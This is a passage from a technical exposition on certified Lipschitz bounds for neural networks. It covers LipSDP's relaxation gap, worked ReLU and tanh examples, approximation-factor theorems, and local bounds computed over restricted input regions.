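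$$\|\Delta f\|^2+\rho\,(1-\|u\|^2)+2\sum_it_i\,(w_i-\alpha v_i)(\beta v_i-w_i)=\rho+z^\top M(\rho,T)\,z .$$

Here $z$ collects $u$ and all the $w_i$, and $M$ is the LipSDP matrix. The added terms are non-negative at every feasible $z$, so the maximum of the right-hand side over all $z$ is an upper bound on $L_{\rm formal}^2$. This maximum is $\rho$ if $M\preceq0$ and infinite otherwise. LipSDP minimises this maximum over the weights. The relaxation gap is therefore a duality gap, and it can be positive because the original problem is not convex.

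The dual of LipSDP shows what the relaxation gives away. It has the same objective and constraints as the quadratic problem, but $z$ is now a random vector, and each constraint has to hold only on average:

$$\text{maximise }\mathbb E\|\Delta f\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\|u\|^2\le1,\quad\mathbb E\,(w_i-\alpha v_i)(\beta v_i-w_i)\ge0 .$$

Let $z$ be a random vector with $\mathbb E\|\Delta x\|^2=1$ that satisfies each neuron's constraint on average. Averaging $z^\top Mz\le0$ gives $\mathbb E\|\Delta f\|^2\le\rho$. The largest possible value of $\mathbb E\|\Delta f\|^2$ equals the smallest feasible $\rho$ because the LMI has strictly feasible solutions. So the LipSDP bound is too large whenever one input difference can violate a neuron's constraint and slack at another can offset the violation in the average.

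### Three neurons 120° apart

A network with two inputs and three ReLU neurons shows this sharing in numbers. Take

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^3\varphi(a_i^\top x),\qquad a_1=\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix},\quad a_2=\begin{bmatrix}-1/2\\ \sqrt3/2\end{bmatrix},\quad a_3=\begin{bmatrix}-1/2\\-\sqrt3/2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The largest singular values of the weight matrices are $\sqrt{1.5}$ and $\sqrt3$, so the norm product is 2.121. The gradient is the sum of the $a_i$ whose neurons are active. Each $a_i$ has length 1, any two sum to a vector of length 1, and all three sum to zero. The formal Lipschitz constant is therefore 1. The true constant is also 1, because some inputs activate only one or two neurons.

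Rotating the plane by 120° permutes the neurons, so averaging a LipSDP solution over the three rotations gives another solution with the same $\rho$ and equal multipliers $t$. The lower right block requires $2t\ge3$. Because the $a_i$ sum to zero, the rest of the LMI reduces to $\rho\ge\frac t2\|W^0\|^2=0.75\,t$. The optimum is $t=1.5$ and $\rho=1.125$, so the bound is $\sqrt{\rho}\approx1.061$ and the relaxation gap is also 1.061.

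The random vector that attains this value has two equally likely input differences, $u=(1,0)$ and $u=(0,1)$. In both cases let each neuron respond with $w_i=\frac12v_i+c$, where $c=1/\sqrt8$. The output then changes by $3c=1.061$, because the $v_i$ sum to zero. The constraint values $w_i(v_i-w_i)=\frac14v_i^2-\frac18$ are:

| Input difference | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $1/8$ | $-1/16$ | $-1/16$ |
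| $(0,1)$ | $-1/8$ | $1/16$ | $1/16$ |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither response is possible for a network with slopes between 0 and 1, but their average passes the test.

Removing one of the three neurons changes neither the formal Lipschitz constant nor the LipSDP bound, so two neurons are enough to produce this gap. The gap also requires two inputs. For a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer, the LipSDP bound always equals the formal Lipschitz constant. Each neuron contributes the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, and the constant is the larger of the sum of the positive products and the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones.

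### At most 25.3% for one hidden layer and one output

Wang and colleagues proved that for one hidden layer and a single output, the relaxation gap is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.253$. They start from the enumeration of slope patterns. Let $a_i$ be neuron $i$'s incoming weight vector multiplied by its outgoing weight $c_i$. With slopes $s_i\in\{0,1\}$, the formal Lipschitz constant is the largest length of $\sum_is_ia_i$. Substituting $s_i=(1+\varepsilon_i)/2$ and adding one more sign $\varepsilon_0$ turns this into

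$$L_{\rm formal}^2=\tfrac14\max_{\varepsilon_i=\pm1}\Bigl\|\sum_{i=0}^n\varepsilon_ia_i\Bigr\|^2,\qquad a_0=\sum_{i=1}^na_i .$$

Maximising a quadratic function over signs $\varepsilon_i = \pm 1$ is a classic hard problem. The natural relaxation replaces the products $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ with the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix that has ones on its diagonal. Yurii Nesterov showed in 1998 that this relaxation overestimates the maximum by a factor of at most $\pi/2$ when the quadratic form is positive semidefinite, as it is here. After taking square roots, the factor is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.253$.

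LipSDP and the natural semidefinite relaxation are dual to each other. The dual of the relaxation minimises $\rho=\frac14\sum_id_i$ over numbers $d_0,\dots,d_n$ such that $\mathrm{diag}(d)-G\succeq0$, where $G$ is the matrix of inner products $a_i^\top a_j$. If the $d_i$ are positive, then $t_i=2\rho c_i^2/d_i$ are LipSDP multipliers for the same $\rho$.

This is useful in practice because the natural relaxation is much faster to solve. Its matrix has one row per neuron plus one extra row, regardless of the number of inputs. For a network with 784 inputs and 256 hidden neurons, Wang and colleagues report 4.1 seconds for the natural relaxation and 758 seconds for LipSDP, and the two bounds agree in every printed digit.

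The factor also follows directly from the averaged problem. Only averages of products matter there, so one can take the optimal random vector to be Gaussian with mean zero. Let $\hat L$ be the LipSDP bound, $p=\Delta f/\hat L$, $e_i=2w_i-v_i$ and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of $v_i$. For slope bounds $[0,1]$, neuron $i$'s constraint becomes $\mathbb E\,e_i^2\le\sigma_i^2$, and $p$ has variance 1. Hence

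$$\hat L=\mathbb E[p\,\Delta f]=\tfrac12\sum_ic_i\,\mathbb E[p\,v_i]+\tfrac12\sum_ic_i\,\mathbb E[p\,e_i]\le\tfrac12\sum_i\bigl(c_i\,\mathbb E[p\,v_i]+|c_i|\,\sigma_i\bigr).$$

For Gaussian variables, $\mathbb E[p\,v_i]=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\mathbb E[\mathrm{sign}(p)\,v_i]$ and $\sigma_i=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\mathbb E|v_i|$. So

$$\hat L\le\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\,\mathbb E\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(p)\,c_iv_i\bigr).$$

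The sum is the size of the output change for the input change $u$ when the neurons with positive terms have slope 1 and the others have slope 0. This sum is at most $L_{\rm formal}\|u\|$, and the average of $\|u\|$ is at most 1.

The constant cannot be made smaller, as shown by a network of many ReLU neurons whose incoming weight vectors are spread evenly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. With all outgoing weights equal to 1 and all biases equal to 0, the network computes approximately a multiple of $\|x\|$. Its true and formal Lipschitz constants agree. As neurons are added, the relaxation gap approaches 1.111 for $d=2$, 1.155 for $d=3$ and 1.222 for $d=10$, and this limit tends to 1.253 as $d$ grows.

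Other polynomial-time methods cannot improve on this factor in the worst case either, unless P = NP. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem of Briët, Regev and Saket that it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum of $\|B\varepsilon\|$ over sign vectors $\varepsilon$ within any factor below $\sqrt{\pi/2}$. This carries over to networks because the maximum is the formal Lipschitz constant of a network with two neurons for each column of $B$. Both neurons have that column as their incoming weights, and their outgoing weights are $1$ and $-1$.

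Pauli and colleagues describe LipSDP as the least conservative bound with polynomial-time guarantees. The theorem supports this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, if bounds are compared by their worst-case factor. The claim does not hold for every individual network, since the relaxed complete set of quadratic constraints for ReLU, discussed earlier, gave a smaller bound on a three-neuron example.

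### Several outputs, and more layers

There seems to be no published guarantee for several outputs, but a similar argument gives one with the weaker constant $\pi/2\approx1.571$. The outgoing weights $c_i$ and the variable $p$ are now vectors, with $\mathbb E\|p\|^2=1$. Let $x_i=(c_i^\top p)\,v_i$. Two Gaussian variables with mean zero satisfy $\mathbb E|gh|\ge\frac2\pi\sqrt{\mathbb E g^2\,\mathbb E h^2}$, so the same decomposition of $\hat L$ gives

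$$\hat L\le\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\sum_ix_i+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac\pi2\,\mathbb E\sum_i|x_i| .$$

Let $P$ be the expected sum of the positive $x_i$ and $N$ the expected absolute sum of the negative ones. Giving slope 1 to exactly the neurons with positive $x_i$ shows that $P\le L_{\rm formal}$, and the opposite choice shows that $N\le L_{\rm formal}$. The right-hand side is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac\pi2+1\bigr)P+\tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac\pi2-1\bigr)N\le\tfrac\pi2\,L_{\rm formal}.$$

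For a classifier with one hidden layer and any number of classes, the relaxation gap is therefore at most 1.571.

Approximation guarantees are harder to prove for networks with more hidden layers, because the gain becomes a polynomial in the slopes whose degree grows with depth. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the maximum of a general polynomial over a cube to within a constant factor. Wang and colleagues note that the polynomials from networks have additional structure from the products of weight matrices, but they know of no theory that exploits it. They leave open whether a guarantee independent of the network exists for deeper networks.

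No constant factor bounds LipSDP's overshoot at all depths. Consider a block with two inputs, five neurons and two outputs, in which neuron $j$ has incoming weights $(\cos\theta_j,\sin\theta_j)$ and outgoing weights $(\cos2\theta_j,\sin2\theta_j)$, where $\theta_j=72^\circ\cdot j$ for $j=0,\dots,4$. Checking all 32 slope patterns gives a formal Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt{1.25}\approx1.118$. LipSDP gives 1.25, with all multipliers equal to 1.25.

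Connecting $\ell$ such blocks in a row gives a network with $\ell$ hidden layers of five neurons. Its formal Lipschitz constant is at most $1.118^\ell$, since the formal constant of the whole network is at most the product of the blocks' formal constants. The LipSDP bound is $1.25^\ell$. To see that it cannot be smaller, let $u$ be a random input difference of length 1 with uniformly distributed direction, and let $y$ be an independent copy of $u$. The neuron responses $w=\frac12(W^0u+W^{1\top}y)$ satisfy every constraint on average. Since $W^1W^0=0$ and $W^1W^{1\top}=2.5\,I$, the block's output difference is $1.25\,y$. Its direction is also uniformly distributed, so the same step applies to the next block with a new independent vector.

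The relaxation gap of this network is at least $1.118^\ell$, or about 3 for ten hidden layers and 265 for fifty. Any upper bound on the gap that holds for all networks must therefore be at least this large at the same depth. The example does not predict the gap on trained networks, because its weights are highly symmetric and trained weights are not.

### Slope patterns that no input produces

The gap between the true and the formal Lipschitz constant has nothing to do with semidefinite programming. Take

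$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1).$$

The first neuron is active for $x>1$ and the second for $x<-1$. The slope of $f$ is 1 in both regions and 0 in between, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. But if the slopes $s_1$ and $s_2$ can vary independently, the gain $s_1+s_2$ reaches 2. The norm product is also 2, so the LipSDP bound must be 2.

The bound overshoots even without biases. The function is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$, and all four numbers stay the same. The overshoot occurs because the neurons' inputs depend on each other. For the same reason, Pauli and colleagues obtained $\sqrt2$ instead of 1 for the ReLU version of MaxMin.

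If the rows of $W^0$ are linearly independent, one can choose an input that gives the neurons any pre-activation values. A ReLU network with one hidden layer then realises every slope pattern, so its true and formal Lipschitz constants are equal whatever the biases. This is usually the case for MNIST networks with one hidden layer of at most 784 neurons. The inputs that realise the worst pattern may look nothing like images, but a global Lipschitz constant covers them too.

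Slopes in deeper layers can't be chosen as freely, because the inputs to those layers are outputs of earlier activations. In the earlier chain $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$, $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$, the second neuron is inactive for every input, so Kuang and colleagues would call it dead. The formal Lipschitz constant is still computed as if both neurons could have slope 1, so it equals the norm product, $10^6$, as does the LipSDP bound.

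A variant shows why such cases are hard to exclude. Let a neuron with output $z$ feed into

$$10^6\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(h-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-a)\bigr).$$

This expression changes only while $z$ lies between $a$ and $a+h$, where its slope is $-10^6$. The large weight matters exactly when some input brings $z$ into that interval, and deciding whether such an input exists is NP-hard in general for deep networks. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) encodes logical formulas in deep ReLU networks with one-dimensional input and concludes that approximating even these networks' Lipschitz constant within a factor below 22/21 is NP-hard.

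### The naive lower bound

The norm $\|W^\ell\cdots W^0\|$ is the gain when every neuron has slope 1, so for slope bounds $[0,1]$ it is a lower bound on the formal constant. Plots often show it as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant itself, but it can exceed the true value. In the example with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$ it equals 2, twice the true value. In the dead-neuron chain it equals $10^6$, although the true value is 0.

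For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, $\frac12\|W^1W^0\|$ is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If no neuron's incoming weights are orthogonal to a direction $r$, the neurons active far from the origin along $r$ are those whose incoming weights have a positive inner product with $r$, and all the others are active far out along $-r$. The Jacobians in these two regions add up to $W^1W^0$, so at least one has norm $\frac12\|W^1W^0\|$ or more. The dead-neuron chain shows that for two hidden layers, no positive multiple of the weight product's norm is a lower bound in general.

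The LipSDP paper's reported agreement with the naive lower bound came from the invalid variant with coupled neurons. If a valid bound with diagonal multipliers came equally close to that lower bound, the relaxation gap on those networks would be small, because the formal constant lies between the two bounds. The true Lipschitz constant would still be unknown.

Fazlyab and colleagues also write that their bounds for MNIST networks almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constant. Nobody can compute the true constant of a network with several hidden layers of ordinary width, so supporting this claim requires a valid lower bound on it. If they again compared their bounds with $\|W^\ell\cdots W^0\|$, the comparison supports the claim only for the formal constant. The gradient norm at a sampled input would have been a valid lower bound, because it is the network's gain at an actual input.

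### Biases that change everything

For the difference of two neurons, $f(x)=\varphi(x+b_1)-\varphi(x+b_2)$ with slope bounds $[0,1]$, the LMI certifies a Lipschitz bound of 1 for all biases. If $b_1=b_2$, the function is constant and its Lipschitz constant is 0, so the bound is too large by an infinite factor.

How quickly the true Lipschitz constant rises from zero as the biases separate depends on the activation. With ReLU, it jumps to 1 as soon as the biases differ, because only one neuron is then active on some interval, although $|f|$ never exceeds $|b_1-b_2|$. With tanh, the slope of $f$ is at most $0.77\,|b_1-b_2|$, so the certified bound remains far too high when the biases are nearly equal.

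Kuang and colleagues turned this into a theorem about wider layers. They consider $d$ ReLU neurons, with $d$ even, incoming weights of 1 and outgoing weights alternating between $-1$ and 1. The norm product is $d$. If all biases are 1, the neurons cancel and the Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and $-1$, the constant is $d/2$. They prove a similar result for tanh with $m=d/2$ pairs of opposite neurons. Equal biases give a constant of 0, and biases that differ by 1 within each pair give at least $m\tanh^2(1)\approx0.58\,m$.

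The formal Lipschitz constant of the ReLU network is $d/2$, and LipSDP computes it exactly. The LipSDP bound is therefore exact for the worst biases, and the entire error comes from ignoring the network's actual biases. No method that uses only the weights and slope bounds can give a tighter bound, because the same bound must hold for both networks.

A third construction uses sine activations, with slope bounds $[-1,1]$. The sum of $2d$ terms $\sin(x+b_i)$ has Lipschitz constant $2d$ if all biases are 0. If the biases are successive multiples of $\pi$, neighbouring terms cancel and the constant is 0. Kuang and colleagues conclude that semidefinite methods can be infinitely loose for sine layers and loose by order $d$ per layer for ReLU and tanh. But their ReLU and tanh examples also include a Lipschitz constant of 0, so the ratio of the bound to the constant is infinite there too, while the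 difference between them grows like $d$. They also infer exponential looseness in deep networks, but their theorems cover only a single hidden layer.

All these cancellations require neurons with equal incoming weights, though their biases may differ. If the biases are also equal, merging the neurons before computing a bound removes the problem. Near-cancellation among many different neurons is harder to detect, and the constructions do not show how common it is in trained networks.

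### How the norm product loses accuracy

Kuang and colleagues also show that the norm product is exact for an activation with a weight matrix on only one side, because some input then puts every neuron at its steepest slope. If the matrix comes before the activation, it must satisfy a mild condition. The norm product can therefore be loose only when an activation has weights on both sides, as in any useful network.

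The norm product also overshoots when the matrices are badly scaled. Suppose that square matrices $W_1,\dots,W_m$ multiply to the identity, with no activations between them. The product of their norms equals the correct value 1 exactly when every matrix stretches all directions equally. Otherwise, some matrix stretches one direction more than another and a later matrix undoes this, but the norm product includes the stretching and not its reversal. Rescaling hidden ReLU neurons can create such a pair of matrices in any network, so every ReLU network (apart from trivial cases) has an equivalent one with an arbitrarily large norm product.

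The cure is to optimise the scaling. With positive diagonal matrices $R_1,\dots,R_\ell$, the rescaled norm product is

$$\min_{R_1,\dots,R_\ell}\ \|W^\ell R_\ell\|\,\|R_\ell^{-1}W^{\ell-1}R_{\ell-1}\|\cdots\|R_1^{-1}W^0\| .$$

For ReLU, this bound is the norm product of an equivalent network. Kuang and colleagues point out that it is valid for every activation whose slopes lie in $[-1,1]$, because diagonal slope matrices commute with the $R_k$. For tanh, one rescales only in the formula and does not change the network.

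The rescaled norm product also has a place inside LipSDP. If one enters the slope bounds $[-1,1]$ into the LMI, the terms that couple neighbouring layers vanish, and the matrix inequality splits into

$$2T_\ell\succeq W^{\ell\top}W^\ell,\qquad T_k\succeq W^{k\top}T_{k+1}W^k,\qquad\rho I\succeq2\,W^{0\top}T_1W^0 .$$

With $T_k$ proportional to $R_k^{-2}$, these are exactly the conditions on the norms in the formula. The rescaled norm product is therefore the LipSDP bound we get by assuming only that no slope exceeds 1 in absolute value. Any improvement LipSDP makes on it comes from also using the fact that the slopes are non-negative.

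Kuang and colleagues give an example in which knowing the sign of the activation's slope tightens the bound. For $f(x)=\varphi(\mu x)-\varphi(\lambda x)$ with $\mu>\lambda>0$, the Lipschitz constant can be as large as $\mu+\lambda$ if the slopes of $\varphi$ lie in $[-1,1]$, but only $\mu$ if they lie in $[0,1]$. When $\lambda$ is close to $\mu$, knowing that the slopes are nonnegative almost halves the bound.

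### One MNIST network

In the MNIST test mentioned at the start, rescaling lowered the norm product from 26.78 to 21.94, and ECLipsE reached 17.88. Kuang and colleagues used a single network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons, trained by stochastic gradient descent to 97% test accuracy. Rescaling accounts for more than half of the absolute improvement, but the two steps are almost equal in percentage terms. Rescaling lowers the bound by 18%, and ECLipsE's value is 19% below that.

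The running times, 31 seconds for rescaling and 4 minutes 46 seconds for ECLipsE, are less informative, because the ECLipsE time probably reflects the solver and its settings more than the method. The experiment ran ECLipsE with the solver SCS at a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ and up to 200,000 iterations, and it took nearly five minutes for two hidden layers. In the timings reported earlier, ECLipsE needed only about three minutes for 100 layers of the same width. The test also left out closed-form rules such as ECLipsE-Fast, which takes a fraction of a second at this size and would be a fairer comparison for a quickly computed bound.

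It did not include LipSDP either, so 17.88 may be slightly above the LipSDP optimum. All three numbers are upper bounds, so they cannot be used to determine how far any of them is from the true Lipschitz constant.

One network cannot establish a typical ratio, though it can disprove a general claim, such as that the norm product is always useless. Kuang and colleagues report that the difference between ECLipsE and the rescaled norm product nearly disappears in other cases, such as training with an adaptive optimiser, but they give no figures. The share that rescaling contributes evidently depends on how the training procedure scales the neurons. It should also depend on depth, since the sign information can make a difference at each additional layer.

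### Other measured gaps

The best data on the relaxation gap come from Wang and colleagues, who trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and bounded the Lipschitz constant of a single class's score. For networks with 8 and 16 neurons, they computed the formal Lipschitz constant by enumeration. For the wider networks, they compared the bound only with the largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs.

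| Hidden neurons | Norm product | LipSDP | Formal constant | Largest sampled gradient | LipSDP relative to best lower value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.035 | 6.531 | 6.527 | 6.527 | 1.001 |
| 16 | 13.936 | 8.801 | 8.799 | 8.795 | 1.000 |
| 64 | 22.501 | 12.573 | unknown | 11.901 | 1.056 |
| 128 | 30.972 | 15.205 | unknown | 13.030 | 1.167 |
| 256 | 35.716 | 18.590 | unknown | 14.610 | 1.272 |

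For the two small networks, the relaxation gap is below 0.1%, far less than the theorem allows. The growing ratio in the last rows need not mean a growing gap, because random inputs cover a shrinking share of the slope patterns. For 256 neurons, sampling provably underestimates the formal Lipschitz constant. The ratio of 1.272 exceeds the theorem's maximum of 1.253, so the constant must be at least 14.83, which is 1.5% more than the largest sampled gradient.

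Wang and colleagues take the closeness of the two columns as empirical evidence that the true and formal constants differ little. These networks have 784 inputs and at most 256 neurons, so the rows of $W^0$ are almost certainly linearly independent, which would make the two constants equal. The LipSDP bound would then exceed the true Lipschitz constant by at most 25.3% at every width in the table. The norm product is between 1.6 and 2.0 times the LipSDP bound.

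For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues used a semidefinite program with the same neuron constraints as LipSDP and measured input changes in the maximum norm. Each hidden layer had 64 ReLU neurons.

| Weight matrices | Product of matrix norms | Semidefinite bound | Largest sampled gradient | Semidefinite bound relative to sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,024 | 529 | 312 | 1.7 |
| 7 | $1.42\times10^7$ | 5,157 | 1,169 | 4.4 |
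| 8 | $8.24\times10^7$ | 8,327 | 1,131 | 7.4 |

For the deepest network, the semidefinite bound is nearly 10,000 times smaller than the product of norms but still more than seven times the largest gradient found. Slope patterns that no input produces, the relaxation gap, and samples that miss the steepest inputs all contribute to the factor of seven, but the measurements do not separate their effects. Enumerating the slope patterns of a few deep but very narrow networks would isolate the relaxation gap, and a gradient-based search for steep inputs would reduce the sampling error.

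## Tightening the bound

A certified bound can be too large because the LMI ignores the biases or because the S-procedure introduces a relaxation gap. Restricting the inputs to a region lets the LMI account for the biases with little extra computation. Polynomial relaxations reduce the relaxation gap, and exact methods remove both sources of error, but neither is practical for networks of ordinary size.

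### Narrower slopes on a region

Many applications need a bound only near one input or within a known operating region. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) adapts LipSDP to this case. The method first bounds the input $v_i$ of every neuron over the region. The smallest and largest slopes of $\varphi$ on that range become the endpoints of the neuron's own interval $[\alpha_i,\beta_i]$, and the LMI otherwise stays the same. The proof still works because each neuron's constraint holds for any two values of $v_i$ in its range. The resulting local bound holds for any two inputs in the region.

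The network $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$ has Lipschitz constant 1, but LipSDP certifies only 2. Now restrict $x$ to the interval from 2 to 4. The first neuron's input lies between 1 and 3, so this neuron is always on and its slope interval is $[1,1]$. The second neuron's input lies between $-5$ and $-3$, so this neuron is always off and its interval is $[0,0]$. With $u$ for the input difference and $w_1,w_2$ for the differences at the neuron outputs, the LMI requires

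$$\rho u^2+2t_1(w_1-u)^2+2t_2w_2^2\ \ge\ (w_1-w_2)^2\quad\text{for all }u,w_1,w_2 .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest possible $\rho$ satisfies

$$\frac1\rho=1-\frac1{2t_1}-\frac1{2t_2}.$$

As the multipliers grow, $\rho$ tends to 1, the correct value on this region. With $t_1=t_2=100$ the certified bound is already 1.005.

### Neurons with a fixed slope

The example also shows a numerical problem. No finite multipliers attain the optimum, so a solver may return enormous values for the fixed neurons and ordinary ones for the rest. It is better to remove fixed neurons before solving. A neuron that is always off contributes nothing to $\Delta f$, and a neuron that is always on passes its input difference through unchanged. For one hidden layer of ReLUs, let the subscript $F$ mark the neurons whose state is unknown and $N$ those that are always on, and put $G=W^1_NW^0_N$. The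 LMI becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}G^\top G-\rho I&W_F^{0\top}T+G^\top W^1_F\\ TW^0_F+W_F^{1\top}G&W_F^{1\top}W^1_F-2T\end{bmatrix}\preceq0 ,$$

with one row per input and one per unknown neuron. In the example no unknown neurons remain and $G=1$, so $\rho=1$ exactly.

In a deeper network, this substitution connects a layer directly to the layer two steps before it, which destroys the block-tridiagonal pattern. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore merge a layer into the next only if all its neurons are fixed. If only some are, their algorithm solves the small program for the others, then sets each fixed neuron's multiplier to a moderately large multiple of the others' average. They prove that raising a fixed neuron's multiplier never makes that layer's inequality harder to satisfy, so a large value is safe, but as the example shows, any finite value can leave the bound slightly above the optimum. After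 each layer, the algorithm checks the matrix inequality and switches to a simpler variant if the solver's answer fails.

### Bounding the neuron inputs

The narrower the ranges of the neuron inputs, the more neurons are fixed. Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to find these ranges. If the inputs fill a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$, the first layer's neuron inputs lie within $W^0c+b^0\pm|W^0|r$, where $|W^0|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. One applies the activation to the ends of each interval and continues with the next layer.

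Hashemi and colleagues enclose each activation function between two straight lines over its input range and maximise the resulting linear expression over the box of the previous layer's neuron inputs. For increasing activation functions, this cannot give narrower ranges than interval arithmetic, which is already exact for one layer over a box. The lines help only if one carries them back through several layers to the network input. For example, let a neuron's input be $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. Interval arithmetic gives $[1,3]-[0,2]=[-1,3]$. But neither ReLU has a negative input, so in terms of $x$, $h=(x+2)-(x+1)=1$.

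Xu and Sivaranjani use the Lipschitz bounds themselves. Their region is a ball of radius $r$ around an input $x_c$. If neuron $i$ in layer $k$ has input $v_i^c$ at $x_c$, its range is

$$v_i^c\pm r\sqrt{(F_k)_{ii}},\qquad F_k=W^{k-1}S_{k-1}^{-1}W^{(k-1)\top},$$

where $S_{k-1}$ comes from the elimination recursion, before one adds the term for the next layer's multipliers. The diagonal entry is a certified $\rho$ for that neuron input alone. Their algorithm, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, computes these ranges, narrows the slopes, chooses the layer's multipliers and moves on, so the computing time grows linearly with depth.

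In the example with $h$, this method gives the exact value 1. Interval arithmetic does better on the chain $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$, $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. Since $y$ is never negative, the second neuron is always off and the bound is 0, even with $x$ unrestricted, whereas LipSDP alone gives $10^6$. For a ball around $x=0$, the Lipschitz method gives the second neuron a range symmetric around zero, which does not exclude the neuron switching on. Both ranges are valid, so one can use their intersection.

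### Why the gain fades

With the ranges from the Lipschitz method, a ReLU is certain to stay in one state as long as

$$r<\frac{|v_i^c|}{\sqrt{(F_k)_{ii}}} .$$

As $r$ grows, more neurons lose their fixed state. Each one widens the ranges in later layers, which causes more neurons there to lose theirs. Once every range contains zero in its interior, all slope intervals are $[0,1]$ and the local bound equals the global one.

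For smooth activations, the change is gradual. The tanh network $f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)$, which differs from the earlier cosine approximation only by a constant, has a global LMI bound of 1. On $|x|\le r$, the two neurons have the same slope interval $[\alpha,\beta]$ because tanh is odd. The formula for two neurons that partly cancel then gives the local bound $\beta-\alpha$.

| Radius $r$ | Slope interval | Local bound | True local constant |
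|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $[0.359,\,0.487]$ | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 0.5 | $[0.181,\,0.786]$ | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| 1 | $[0.071,\,1]$ | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| 2 | $[0.010,\,1]$ | 0.990 | 0.933 |

The bound is exact for regions up to $r=1$, because the two neurons reach opposite ends of their slope interval at the same input. In larger regions no input does this, so the bound is slightly too large.

Hashemi and colleagues saw the same trend on random tanh networks, where the ratio of the local to the global bound approached 1 as they enlarged a cube around the origin. They also tested a ReLU network for MNIST with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons, trained to resist small perturbations. When every pixel of one test image could change by up to 0.0589, the local bound was 6.75 and the global bound was 14.38. They give no running times. On a small random ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden layers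 of 100 neurons, their local bounds were tighter than those of two methods that need less computation, one based on interval propagation and the other on linear programming.

### ECLipsE-Gen-Local and the Jacobian

ECLipsE-Gen-Local has three variants. Acc gives every neuron its own multiplier, Fast uses one per layer, and CF uses a closed-form expression instead of a semidefinite solver. When slopes are non-negative, CF replaces the lower slope with zero to choose the multipliers, so it gains little from a ReLU that is always active unless every neuron's slope in the layer is fixed.

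Xu and Sivaranjani first tested random networks with five inputs on a ball of radius 1. With 20 layers of ReLUs, Acc gave bounds at least as tight as LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron. For deeper networks with ELU activations, they compared Acc with split LipSDP, which applies LipSDP to ten-layer pieces. Acc without parallel computation took about as long as split LipSDP with three parallel workers, and CF took almost no time. Acc's bound was more than $10^7$ times smaller than split LipSDP's on one network with 40 layers of 100 neurons, and more than $10^9$ times smaller on one with 60 layers of 120 neurons. Part of the difference comes from splitting the network and part from comparing a local bound with a global one. Xu and Sivaranjani attribute such extreme cases to regions where the function is nearly flat.

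The paper states the correct general rule, which takes the smallest and largest slopes over a neuron's range, but its formulas for ELU and tanh do not follow it. For ELU with parameter $a$, it gives the lower slope as $a$ for ranges that include negative inputs, although the slope there is $ae^v$. With $a=1$, every neuron would get the interval $[1,1]$, as if the activation were the identity. For tanh on a range from $l$ to $u$, the printed upper slope is $1-\tanh^2(\min(|l|,|u|))$, which is too small when zero lies inside the range. In the last row of the tanh table, this formula would give a supposed upper bound of 0.41, less than half the true value. The printed intervals for ReLU and leaky ReLU do not depend on the range, so they cannot be what the code used for its local bounds. The ELU and tanh formulas may also be misprints, but anyone relying on the ELU bounds should check the intervals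 in the code.

The claim that the bounds approach the exact Jacobian norm on small regions comes from a separate test with leaky ReLUs of lower slope 0.01. The networks had 5, 30 and 60 layers of 128 neurons, and the region's radius shrank from 5 to 1/3125. For the 30-layer network, the norm product is $3.07\times10^{10}$ and the Jacobian at the centre has norm 0.0015. The Acc bound dropped sharply at radius 1/25 and the Fast bound at 1/125, and both came close to 0.0015 at smaller radii.

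This result is correct, but much of it follows from the activation function. Once no neuron can cross its kink, the network is affine on the region, and merging its layers gives exactly the norm of its single Jacobian. The main achievement is obtaining ranges narrow enough to rule out crossings for about 3,700 hidden neurons at a radius of 1/25. At larger radii the comparison does not measure tightness, because the network may be unusually flat at the centre. Measuring tightness there would require searching the whole region for the steepest input.

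For smooth activations, the slopes vary within any region, so the LMI bound can only converge to the Jacobian norm as the radius shrinks. The CF bound may not converge to it. At $x=0$, the tanh network above has derivative 0 because both neurons have slope 0.42 and their contributions cancel. If CF replaces the lower slope with 0, its bound cannot fall below 0.42.

### Polynomial relaxations

A relaxation gap remains even with narrower slope bounds. The S-procedure multiplies each constraint by a non-negative constant, while a higher-order relaxation uses a non-negative polynomial in the input and neuron differences, usually a sum of squares, so the multiplier can vary with those differences.

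For the three neurons 120° apart, LipSDP certified a bound of 1.061 instead of 1 because neuron 1's constraint value was $1/8$ for the input difference $(1,0)$ and $-1/8$ for $(0,1)$, which average to zero. Multiplying the constraint by $u_2^2$, the square of the input difference's second component, turns the $1/8$ into zero and makes the average $-1/16$. Because this average is negative, the higher-order constraint rules out this random vector.

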